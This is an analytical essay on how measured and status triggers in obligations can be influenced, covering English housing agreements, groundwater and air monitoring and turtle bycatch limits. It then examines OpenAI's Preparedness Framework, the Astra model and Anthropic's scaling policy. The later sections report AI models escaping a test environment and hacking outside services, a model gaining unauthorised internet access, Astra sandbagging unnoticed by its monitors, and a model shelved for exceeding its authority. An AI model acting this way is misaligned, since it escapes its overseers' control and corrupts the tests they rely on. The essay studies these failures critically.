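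In January 2026 Kean rejected all but five of the requests that remained at the end of the inquiry. The legal test is whether an obligation still serves a useful purpose, or would serve it equally well if modified. Hodson argued that an obligation serves no useful purpose if it makes a development impossible. Kean disagreed, holding that an obligation may usefully prevent further building until the developer performs it, even if the developer cannot afford to.

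This gives a negative obligation considerable force, since a council can insist that no more homes are built without the infrastructure, though it may end up with neither. Pugh-Smith argues in *Releasing stalled housing sites* that the case law does not settle whether viability matters, so a court or another inspector could disagree with Kean. Pugh-Smith is a barrister and mediator whose colleagues represented Hodson, but his point about the case law does not depend on which side he favours.

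### The 2026 measures for stalled sites

Some developers have built their affordable homes but cannot find a buyer. Agreements often require a sale to a registered provider, usually a housing association, before people can move into more of the developer's full-price homes. The Home Builders Federation, an industry body, counted 8,500 such unsold affordable homes in October 2025, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Residential developments*. A ban on occupation can therefore stop a developer that is willing to meet its obligations.

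In January 2026 the government announced a temporary process for renegotiating these agreements, set out in MHCLG's *Policy statement* (2026). The developer must first have made all reasonable efforts to find a provider, according to the ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). Pugh-Smith lists the other main conditions:

- the developer must have listed the homes on a national clearing service by 1 June 2026;
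- the homes must have been on the service for six weeks without attracting a reasonable offer;
- the homes must be due for completion by 1 December 2027.

The government expects councils to agree changes within twelve weeks after that six-week period. If the developer does not complete the homes by 1 December 2027, it loses the concession and the original mix of affordable housing applies again. This gives the developer a reason to finish quickly.

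The developer can also influence whether it qualifies, by marketing the homes half-heartedly or dismissing a low bid as unreasonable. The public listing makes this harder, and the policy suggests asking a third party when the council and developer disagree about a bid. These measures deal with a shortage of buyers for affordable homes and do not create a general right to postpone school or road payments. The government had also promised a "full reset" of section 106 for spring 2026.

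### Better triggers, dates and definitions

The simplest remedy is to collect money earlier and in smaller amounts. On the 200-home site, the council could ask for £250,000 at the occupation of the 1st, 50th, 100th and 150th homes. A developer that stopped at 99 would then have paid £500,000, slightly more than the £495,000 attributable to those homes. It would also have less reason to stop, because the next payment would be £250,000 instead of £1 million.

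A ban that takes effect only at the last home is much weaker. The Holt agreement prohibited selling or occupying half the full-price homes until half the affordable ones were ready, and the last full-price home until all the affordable ones were ready. With 38 affordable homes and 47 full-price ones, a developer could fill 46 full-price homes after providing only 19 affordable ones. If the ban were its only duty, it could avoid providing the other 19 by leaving one full-price home empty.

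A long-stop date is a fixed date by which a duty falls due even if its trigger has not occurred. For example, the school payment could be due at the 100th occupation or three years after work starts, whichever comes first. The developer that stopped at 99 homes would still have to pay. Section 106 allows payments on specified dates, and Norton Rose Fulbright lists anniversaries of the start of work among the common triggers. The amount should depend on how many homes the developer has built. Otherwise, a company that stopped at 20 homes in a slump would owe the contribution for 200.

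A long-stop date does not ensure that the developer can pay, and a ban on occupation gives the council no leverage once the developer has no more homes to fill. The Chilmington agreement requires bonds for the education and highways contributions. Such bonds support payments that are due, so they would probably be of little use against a developer that stopped building before the trigger, unless the agreement also had a long-stop date.

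The parties can prevent a repeat of the Norfolk Homes case by extending the deed to later section 73 permissions. Holgate also suggests defining the development by its site and main features, so that the obligation applies whichever permission the developer uses. Of the two, only this broader wording could have covered the Hitchins site, where the second permission came from an ordinary new application. Hitchins would then still have owed the last two instalments after an inspector found the payment unjustified, and for the first five years only the council could have agreed to release it.

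## Groundwater and air monitoring: obligations triggered by measurements

Some duties depend on measurements that require instruments and judgement, such as the groundwater level or the amount of soot in the air, whereas a council can count occupied homes by sending someone to look. Whoever controls the measurements can influence the trigger by choosing what to measure, where, on which days and against which baseline.

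Triggers based on measurements are common in adaptive management, in which an authority lets a project start before anyone knows how much harm it will do, monitors the effects, and changes the rules as evidence comes in. This makes sense when effects are hard to predict, since it could take decades to be certain how an aquifer or a deer herd will respond. However, an authority can use a vague promise to adjust the rules later to justify approving a project now.

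Schultz and Nie's *Decision-Making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning* (2012) examines a partial remedy: agreeing in advance what the authority will do if monitoring shows a particular result. On the Pinedale Anticline, a gas field in Wyoming, the trigger is a 15 percent fall in the mule deer population. The Bureau of Land Management, the federal agency in charge of the land, must then choose from a list of responses, such as buying out leases or improving habitat. On land belonging to the timber company Plum Creek, the trigger is a 1°C rise in stream temperature associated with logging, and the response is better protection for the land along the stream's banks.

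### What makes a measured trigger enforceable

An enforceable trigger must state an indicator, a value and a response. At Pinedale, these are the number of deer, a 15 percent fall in that number, and the list of measures. Schultz and Nie also want the plan to specify when monitoring takes place, how soon the response must follow, and which activities may continue in the meantime. The response is often the weakest part. Critics of a salmon plan for the Columbia River said its triggers should require action to help the fish, not just more meetings.

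Whether a monitoring commitment can be enforced depends on its legal form as well as its wording. One US Bureau of Land Management land-use plan promised that off-road vehicle use "will be monitored and closed if warranted". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that this promise was unenforceable, because such plans generally state priorities and do not bind the agency to particular acts.

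According to Schultz and Nie, courts are more willing to step in when an agency must monitor before it can do something it wants to do. In a case about salmon in California's Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers, the agencies had to show each year that they met the plan's standards before deciding how much water to deliver. The court upheld the plan because its monitoring and mitigation were enforceable. The monitoring requirement works like a ban on occupying the 50th home, since a missing measurement holds up the water deliveries.

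Under its 2006 grazing rules, the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) could not correct a rancher's practices until monitoring data showed that a change was necessary. But the agency lacked the money and staff for even minimal monitoring, so the grazing could continue when measurements were missing.

Courts can check whether an agency monitors at all, but they seldom judge how well. At Pinedale, the gas companies had a large role in developing the monitoring plans and writing the monitoring contracts. Environmental groups also objected to two of BLM's choices that could make the trigger harder to reach.

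The first was to combine the Pinedale deer with a larger herd from the surrounding county. Suppose 2,000 deer live around the gas field and 8,000 live elsewhere. If half the deer around the gas field disappear, the combined herd falls by only 10 percent, and BLM does not have to respond.

BLM also measured the decline from 2006, six years after drilling had intensified. Suppose a herd had already fallen from 5,000 to 3,500 by then. A further 15 percent decline would leave 2,975 deer, about 40 percent fewer than before the drilling. An agency may have good reasons for choosing a later baseline, such as better data, but the measured decline then excludes the earlier losses.

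### The plan to pump groundwater to Las Vegas

Las Vegas gets about 90 percent of its water from the Colorado River. In 1989 its water district applied for rights to groundwater in rural valleys to the north. The Southern Nevada Water Authority took over the applications and planned a 300-mile pipeline, a multibillion-dollar project according to Bloomberg Law's *Southern Nevada Proposed Water Pipeline*. In March 2012, after the courts had undone earlier approvals, the State Engineer, Nevada's chief water regulator, granted the authority almost 84,000 acre-feet a year from four valleys. An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons.

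The permits required the authority to follow monitoring, management and mitigation plans. Under such a plan, the operator monitors water levels, manages the effects by changing how much it pumps and where, and mitigates any harm, for example by supplying water to a rancher whose well has failed.

White Pine County and other opponents appealed. In *White Pine County v. King* (2013), Judge Robert Estes sent the permits back to the State Engineer. The plans provided for mitigation of "unreasonable effects" without adequately defining the measured change that would require it. Estes therefore ordered the State Engineer to define standards, thresholds or triggers so that mitigation decisions would not be arbitrary. *Landmark Ruling Rejects Disastrous Water Project in Nevada, Utah* (2013), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the plaintiffs, quotes him as calling the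 allocation "arbitrary, capricious and premature". That seems right, because a regulator that does not know enough to set a trigger can hardly know that a trigger would prevent serious harm.

Estes also ordered the State Engineer to include two Utah counties in the plan, recalculate how much water was available in Spring Valley, the largest source, and avoid conflicts with existing water rights. In an undisturbed valley, plants and evaporation remove roughly as much groundwater as rain and snow add. Pumping can continue indefinitely only if it lowers the water table enough to reduce those losses by as much as the wells take.

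A simulation suggested that after 200 years the project would have captured only 84 percent of that water. The other 16 percent of the 61,127 acre-feet granted in Spring Valley, about 9,780 acre-feet, would still leave the valley each year in addition to what the wells removed. According to the Nevada State Engineer's *Ruling #6446*, Estes saw "no equilibrium in sight".

The result depended partly on where the model placed the wells. The simulation spread 81 wells across the valley, although the permits covered only 15 sites. At a new hearing in 2017, the authority relied on a layout of 101 wells, and a ranch owner objected that only the 15 sites should count. Like DTE Energy's forecast of its own emissions, the calculation used assumptions that the applicant could influence.

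The State Engineer had tried to overturn the 2013 order, but the Nevada Supreme Court declined to review it, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Supreme Court won't wade into fight over Las Vegas water pipeline*. In 2018 he denied, under protest, the authority's water rights and approved a new mitigation plan. More than sixty pages of his ruling concern that plan, which has separate provisions for existing water rights and for different groups of valleys.

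In *White Pine County v. Wilson* (2020), Estes reaffirmed his earlier opinion. By then the authority had cut its use of Colorado River water through conservation and recycling. Its spokesman said it would not need the pipeline in the next 30 years, according to The Nevada Independent's *Commissioner calls on water authority to look in different direction*. In May 2020 the authority's board shelved the project indefinitely. Better triggers had not solved the problem of how much water was available, and because the authority never pumped any through the pipeline, nobody knows whether the new triggers would have worked.

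### Why the trigger must come well before the harm

Pumping lowers the water level around the wells first, and the effect spreads outwards over years or decades. When the pumps stop, water flows in from the surrounding aquifer, so levels near the wells recover but levels farther away can keep falling. An operator that stops pumping as soon as the water level reaches the trigger may therefore still dry up a distant spring.

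Suppose a spring dries up once the water level beneath it has fallen 10 feet, and pumping lowers that level by half a foot a year. Hydrologists expect it to fall another 3 feet after the pumps stop. Confirming the reading, settling any dispute and shutting the wells together take two years, during which the level falls by 1 foot. Natural variation and measurement error could hide another foot of decline. The trigger must then be set at a decline of no more than 10 − 3 − 1 − 1 = 5 feet.

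In general, the trigger should be at most *H* − *L* − *rt* − *e*, where *H* is the decline at which harm occurs, *L* is the further decline after pumping stops, *r* is the decline per year during a response time of *t* years, and *e* is the possible error in the reading. In this example, a trigger at 8 feet could allow a decline of 13 feet, even though it is set 2 feet short of the harmful decline. Even if the operator stopped pumping at 7.9 feet, just short of the trigger, the decline would reach 10.9 feet and the spring would dry up.

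The water reaches the 5-foot trigger after ten years, when the spring is still flowing. A city that had spent billions on a pipeline would have to turn it off because of a forecast, so it would have a strong reason to dispute the reading. Each year of argument would use up another half foot of the margin. The 3-foot allowance may also become too small, because the decline after shutdown generally depends on how long and how heavily the wells have pumped.

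At Pinedale, some people also feared that monitoring would detect damage to deer too late to repair it. Schultz and Nie recommend several triggers, which they compare to traffic lights. In the groundwater example, a yellow light at 3 feet could require the operator to pump less and arrange other supplies, while a red light at 5 feet would shut the wells. The operator might resist the first step less because it costs less, and taking it would make the second easier to carry out.

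### Cleaner air on monitored days

The US federal government sets air-quality standards, but state and local governments run the monitors that show whether an area meets them. An area that fails faces stricter rules, including tougher limits on new factories, so local officials have an interest in low readings. Regulators can avoid this problem for a single permit by counting a plant's potential to emit, but they can judge a whole area's air only by measuring it.

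Many monitors for particle pollution collect a sample only once every six days. The EPA announces the schedule in advance, according to Murez's *Study* (2021), a University of Oregon article on research by the economist Eric Zou. Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) used 13 years of NASA satellite data to compare the air in monitored areas on sampling days and other days. The satellite recorded data on both, and nobody on the ground controlled the satellite. A six-day cycle falls on every day of the week equally often, so ordinary differences between weekdays and weekends cannot explain a gap between sampling days and other days.

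Zou found that the air was worse on unmonitored days, by less than 2 percent on average. The gap was largest when pollution was high and a city was most at risk of violating the standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. According to the American Economic Association, the counties with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of wood-product manufacturing and mining. That pattern suggests some likely polluters but does not prove that any particular company timed its emissions.

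The state or local agency ran the monitor in these cases, but a polluter could still influence the readings if it knew the sampling schedule. Suppose the agency samples every sixth day and a factory cuts its emissions by 20 percent on those days only. The samples would show a 20 percent improvement, but the factory's total emissions would have fallen by only about 3.3 percent. Daily sampling would remove this opportunity, and unannounced sampling days would make it much harder to exploit.

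### Monitors that stop on bad days

A local government that runs the monitor can also skip the measurement. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for monitors that stopped sampling when the authorities expected dirty air. They compared the timing of gaps in the data with the timing of air-quality alerts, which local governments issued from their own pollution forecasts. If monitors fail at random, gaps should be no more common on alert days than on other days.

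The researchers first examined a monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey. They suspected that someone had deliberately shut it down in 2013 during "Bridgegate", a traffic jam that officials caused by closing lanes to a major bridge. The monitor's sampling rate was 33 percent lower on days with pollution alerts. For example, if it normally produced samples on nine out of ten scheduled days, it would have done so on only six out of ten alert days.

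Mu and colleagues then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. At the usual 5 percent significance level, about 65 of 1,300 monitors would fail the test by chance even if nobody had manipulated any of them, so the researchers used statistical methods designed for large numbers of tests. Their results are good evidence of a pattern, but they cannot show why a technician turned off a particular machine. Heat or heavy pollution might also make some equipment fail more often on alert days.

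Here local governments controlled both the monitor and the forecast of when readings were likely to be high, much as AI developers run their own capability tests. Skipping a sample could avoid triggering an obligation without reducing pollution. The researchers suggest filling the gaps with satellite data or estimates from other monitors. A regulator could also treat an unexplained gap on an alert day as a high reading, which would remove the incentive to switch off the monitor.

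### Observers on Hawaii's swordfish boats

Hawaii's shallow-set longline fishery catches swordfish on long lines of baited hooks, which sometimes hook or entangle sea turtles. If the fleet hooks or entangles leatherback turtles 16 times in a year, the fishery closes for the rest of that year, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Hawaiʻi Shallow-set Longline Fishery Interactions with Leatherback Sea Turtles* (2026). The agency places an observer on every trip, and by 27 May 2026 the observers had recorded eight such cases.

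The fishery reached its limit with the sixteenth leatherback turtle, and on 18 November 2011 the agency closed it for the rest of the year. A captain could not prevent this by choosing which trips to report or leaving a turtle out of the logbook. The surest way to keep the season open was to catch fewer turtles by fishing elsewhere, changing equipment or fishing less. All of these reduce the harm as well as the count.

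Under an annual limit for the whole fleet, one careless boat can still use up much of the allowance and close the season for everyone, while a careful captain bears the cost of avoiding turtles and shares the benefit with competitors. The National Marine Fisheries Service also noted that annual limits don't allow it to respond quickly when boats start catching turtles at an unexpectedly high rate, so in 2020 it added limits of two leatherbacks and five North Pacific loggerheads per trip, according to the Federal Register. The same rule removed the annual fleet limit of 17 loggerheads.

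### What independent measurement leaves open

Evidence from China suggests that better measurement can reduce pollution, but that monitors do not always stay independent. According to *Informed Enforcement*, officials took more and better-targeted action against local firms after the government introduced real-time air monitors, and total pollution fell. The environment ministry later hired six outside companies to run monitoring stations and paid their operating costs, so that they would not depend on the cities they monitored.

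The cities could still offer these companies other work. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) reports that, after the reform, a company's chance of winning contracts from a local government it monitored rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. Local officials still eligible for promotion drove the increase, and the researchers found no effect among those aged 58 and older. After a city signed such a contract, reported pollution at its stations fell. The city might have cleaned up its air at the same time, but there is no obvious reason for a cleanup to begin when a city hires its monitor. Banning such contracts would address the problem more directly than changing again who pays for the monitoring.

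Even an accurate count does not determine where the limit should be. A year after the 2011 closure in Hawaii, the fisheries agency raised the leatherback limit from 16 to 26, based on a new assessment of the fishery's effects. In 2014 the observers counted 16 leatherbacks, which would have closed the fishery under the old limit, but under the new one the boats could keep fishing. The agency restored the limit of 16 in 2020. The assessment may have been sound, but the change shows that a regulator can change a trigger that the boats cannot easily manipulate.

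The limit may change again. In March 2026 the Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council, which recommends fishing rules to the federal government, called the trip limits and the annual limit burdensome, according to Samoa News' *WestPac Fishery Council demands inclusion of cultural value in federal prioritization framework* (2026). The fishery produces about half of US swordfish, so closures are costly. Samoa News' *WestPac advances sea turtle actions* reports that the council plans to consider an amendment in December and take final action the following March. The council wants to examine the economic cost of the trip limits and whether crew training since 2024 has improved the condition of released turtles. If more released turtles survive, the council will have a better case for a higher limit. The existing rules stay in force in the meantime.

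## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Astra model

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, first published its Preparedness Framework, a safety policy for its AI models, in December 2023. The framework defines dangerous levels of ability, and OpenAI itself runs the tests and decides what the results mean. Hawaii's swordfish fleet, by contrast, neither sets its turtle limit nor counts the turtles. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the highest level, for which the framework prescribes a halt to development. The company began releasing the model less than four weeks later.

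### The High and Critical thresholds

The version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* in force at the time was dated 15 April 2025. It covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). It is meant to prevent severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat.

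In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks for attackers, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

OpenAI may develop a model rated High under suitable security, but it must add safeguards against severe harm before deploying the model. For a model rated Critical, those safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. For example, a model that can break into hardened systems might break into OpenAI's own during development.

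OpenAI first runs automated tests, with scores set in advance that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which also weighs other evidence and can order deeper testing by experts. The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints its members, makes the final decision and can act without the group's recommendation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions and the full board can reverse them, but nobody outside OpenAI has a vote.

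### Whether the duty to halt changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) scored each model's risk before and after safeguards, on a scale from low to critical. It allowed a model to "be developed further" only if its score after safeguards was "high" or below. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had "specified safeguards and security controls" for that level.

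| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What allows development to continue | Safeguards that bring the remaining risk down to high | A specified standard for Critical models, and safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk |
| A forecast that a model will become Critical | Triggers the same duty | Calls for extra safeguards, but does not clearly trigger the halt |
| Safety research during a halt | Allowed | No stated exception |
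| Unknown flaws that a Critical cyber model can exploit | In all software projects | In many hardened critical systems |

Both versions let OpenAI continue work on Critical models behind adequate safeguards. OpenAI can end the halt partly by writing a standard, although the word "halt" sounds stricter than the 2023 wording. In April 2025 OpenAI had no standard for Critical models, and the examples in the framework's appendix covered only High models. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

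The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the 2025 version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had generally not stated how confident it must be that the safeguards work.

The revision made the definition of Critical cyber ability easier to meet. Hardly any model could exploit flaws in all software projects, so under the 2023 wording OpenAI could have denied for a long time that a model met that part of the definition. The revision makes the duty apply sooner in this respect, but it also made the duty less definite in others.

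### When another developer has weaker safeguards

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that OpenAI's precautions achieve less once attackers can get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release and judge that adjusting would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

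Suppose attackers need a month to defeat OpenAI's safeguards, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose safeguards last an hour. OpenAI could then accept safeguards that last a day, if it judged that the total risk would hardly rise. Its safeguards would have to remain stronger than the competitor's, but the weakest developer would still influence how much protection everyone else provides.

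The Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, so a competitor's conduct can influence that judgement. The framework does not require a public announcement when it does. OpenAI did not invoke the adjustment clause in its August and September posts about Astra.

### How a developer can influence a capability trigger

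A developer can delay the discovery of a dangerous ability by testing less often. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test its models whenever effective compute more than doubled. Suppose a training run will use 16 units of compute and a dangerous ability appears at 5. A developer that tests at 2, 4, 8 and 16 units finds the ability at 8, but one that tests only at the end doesn't find it until 11 units after it appeared. The 2025 version of the framework still provides for tests during development but sets no interval. OpenAI chooses a checkpoint for testing if its own forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage.

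The result also depends on how hard the developer tries to draw out the model's abilities, a process called elicitation. OpenAI commits to testing versions that rarely refuse, at their highest settings and with the best available supporting software. It treats the result as a lower bound because someone may later find a better method. In an example from the 2023 version, staff discover a more effective prompting technique and then expect a model to become Critical within six months. A developer that had not looked for the technique would have had no reason to stop.

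A model itself may distort the test by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could do this without its monitors noticing when testers pushed it to evade them. In other tests, OpenAI had found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules. But Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, according to the system card quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The 2025 framework calls for methods that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, a cautious estimate of what the model could really do.

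The triggers also depend on how OpenAI interprets its own definitions. Reasonable people can disagree about how many hardened systems count as "many". For self-improvement, one test of Critical capability is whether a model makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. A developer could confirm this only after months of acceleration. A "superhuman research-scientist agent" also counts as Critical, which could trigger the duty earlier, but OpenAI decides when an agent fits that description.

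Finally, the developer can remove a threshold. Under the 2023 framework, a model was rated Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025, arguing that it did not fit its definition of severe harm, and now handles it through other policies. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. A model that crossed the old persuasion threshold today would not trigger a halt.

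### An assessment of twelve companies' frameworks

Other developers leave themselves similar discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by SaferAI researchers in December 2025, compares twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gives quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

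Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

| Part of the assessment | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
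| Governance | 20% | 75% |

All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including a pause in development. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. The researchers warned that companies that measure their risk against that of competitors could weaken their standards together.

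The researchers scored what companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and acknowledged that scoring involved subjective judgement. One of them, Siméon Campos, was also lead author of the risk management framework they used as a benchmark. The low overall scores partly reflect a comparison with industries that have had decades to develop their practices. The gap between 18 and 54 percent is harder to excuse, because at least one AI company had already made each of the stronger commitments.

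### From the first warning to the release of Astra

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved. In response, OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored this work in stages.

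OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent.

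OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Some training and testing of Astra continued, while a significant number of other tasks waited for stricter security. OpenAI also promised to "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes this as a rewrite already under way.

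The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra the company's first Critical model. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of building attacks from known software flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed ones, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and, in a separate test, took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

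In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. In OpenAI's own tests, the model refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Other systems were meant to catch harmful requests that Astra did not refuse. In OpenAI's simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with tighter limits on access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

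### Which pauses the framework required

On 20 September a research model in training exploited a faulty network setting to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the model it had just released. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company saying the shelved model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization".

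| What OpenAI held back | When | Reason it gave | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models using code or internet tools in research clusters | From July, restored in stages | Hugging Face incident | No |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks, reported on 18 August | The incident and, in the August post, also Astra | Probably not |
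| Astra work below the new security standard | From 7 August | Possible Critical ability | Yes |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Stronger safety and security for training future versions of Astra | Probably |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days from 20 September | A model gained internet access | No |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in late September | The model's behaviour | Unclear |

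The two-week pause is hard to classify because OpenAI explained it in different ways. On 18 August it cited both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, and told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 1 September it said it had paused after the incident to secure its training systems. The pause covered OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment, not just Astra, which suggests OpenAI would have had reason to pause even without the Critical threshold.

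The case that the restrictions on Astra were mandatory is much stronger. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is less clear. The framework forbids OpenAI from releasing a model with High or Critical capability without sufficient protection against the model's own harmful actions. If GPT-6.1 was as capable as its predecessor, a tendency to exceed its authority could have caused it to fail this requirement. However, OpenAI referred to its safety standards in general and did not cite a threshold.

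The July attack happened before OpenAI had designated any model Critical, which shows that a model can cause damage outside the company before it receives that designation. It also shows that a company may need to stop work because of how a model behaves as well as what it can do. The attack fell far short of the framework's definition of severe harm, so it does not prove that the threshold was too high.

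### Whether the trigger worked

OpenAI acted before it had proof, in what Karnofsky calls the grey zone. It paused work in the 25 days before the formal designation, though it could have kept developing Astra as before while running more tests. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said that researchers could not proceed until their work met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

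The Hugging Face incident also gave OpenAI reasons to tighten security, so the framework does not account for all of these changes. Its effect is clearest in the measures that applied specifically because of Astra's possible Critical rating. After 7 August, OpenAI monitored Astra whenever it was used with tools, whereas for other models of similar ability it required this only during reinforcement learning and evaluations. These measures addressed the danger itself and were in place weeks before the release.

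The argument that OpenAI narrowed its duty starts from the word "halt". The company kept training Astra where the work met its new security requirements. It restarted its largest run, the most important work it had paused, four days before it declared the condition met by formally designating Astra Critical. It released the model two days after the designation. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before reaching this point, but it had not published the update when it made the designation.

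OpenAI can answer that the 2025 wording let it continue development once it had specified suitable safeguards, and that it specified them in August. That reading is reasonable, but it means the company wrote the standard when it had the most to lose from a demanding one. By contrast, a factory whose emissions pass 100 tons a year cannot choose its own best available control technology, because the permitting authority sets the limit. Astra's safeguards may well have been adequate, but outsiders had no earlier Critical standard to check them against.

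On this evidence, the threshold changed how OpenAI developed Astra, and the company did not avoid triggering it. But the duty that followed was weak because OpenAI had left the standard for Critical models blank in April 2025. When it needed a standard sixteen months later, in August 2026, it could set one without rewriting the framework.

### What the framework requires now

OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework by late November 2026. When it designated Astra Critical, it linked to its April 2025 announcement of the second version. In May 2026 it had published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet new laws, but it still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks. The instruction to halt development of Critical models therefore still stands, and the text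 still includes the outdated statement that OpenAI has no such models.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which is also Critical in cybersecurity. It is the first model OpenAI has released at the High threshold for self-improvement, according to the system card quoted by thezvi. At that level, the 2025 framework specifically requires only High-standard security controls. The next self-improvement threshold, Critical, would again require a halt until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards.

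OpenAI's current practices go further than its 2025 framework. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which the company published on 18 November, describes training frontier models without live internet access and requiring a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that the risk is acceptable, and has begun to let outside assessors such as METR work inside the company. But until OpenAI writes these practices into the framework, it can relax them without the internal review that the framework prescribes for revisions.

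Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing whether to keep some future models inside their laboratories or stop training more advanced ones, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which draws on interviews by Axios. Neither company has announced such a decision for its next generation of models. If OpenAI kept a Critical model in the laboratory, its framework would still apply, because it also requires OpenAI to protect against severe harm during development.

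## Anthropic's pause commitment and its lead over competitors

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised not to train or deploy dangerous models until it had suitable safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with duties that depend on its competitors. One duty requires Anthropic to delay its work only while it has a significant lead. The lead is a status trigger, and a pause can end it because competitors can catch up while Anthropic waits.

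### The promise of 2023 and its early revisions

Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), restates the company's original commitment not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safety and security measures kept the risk acceptably low. If a model's abilities exceeded what the safeguards could handle, the company would have to stop until the safeguards were adequate.

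The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but intentionally left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, much as OpenAI left its standard for Critical models blank.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late and left basic prompting techniques out of other tests. In one field it had not designed the tests to check the promised sixfold safety buffer. It judged that these shortfalls added minimal risk, then dropped the sixfold figure and lengthened one testing interval from three months to six.

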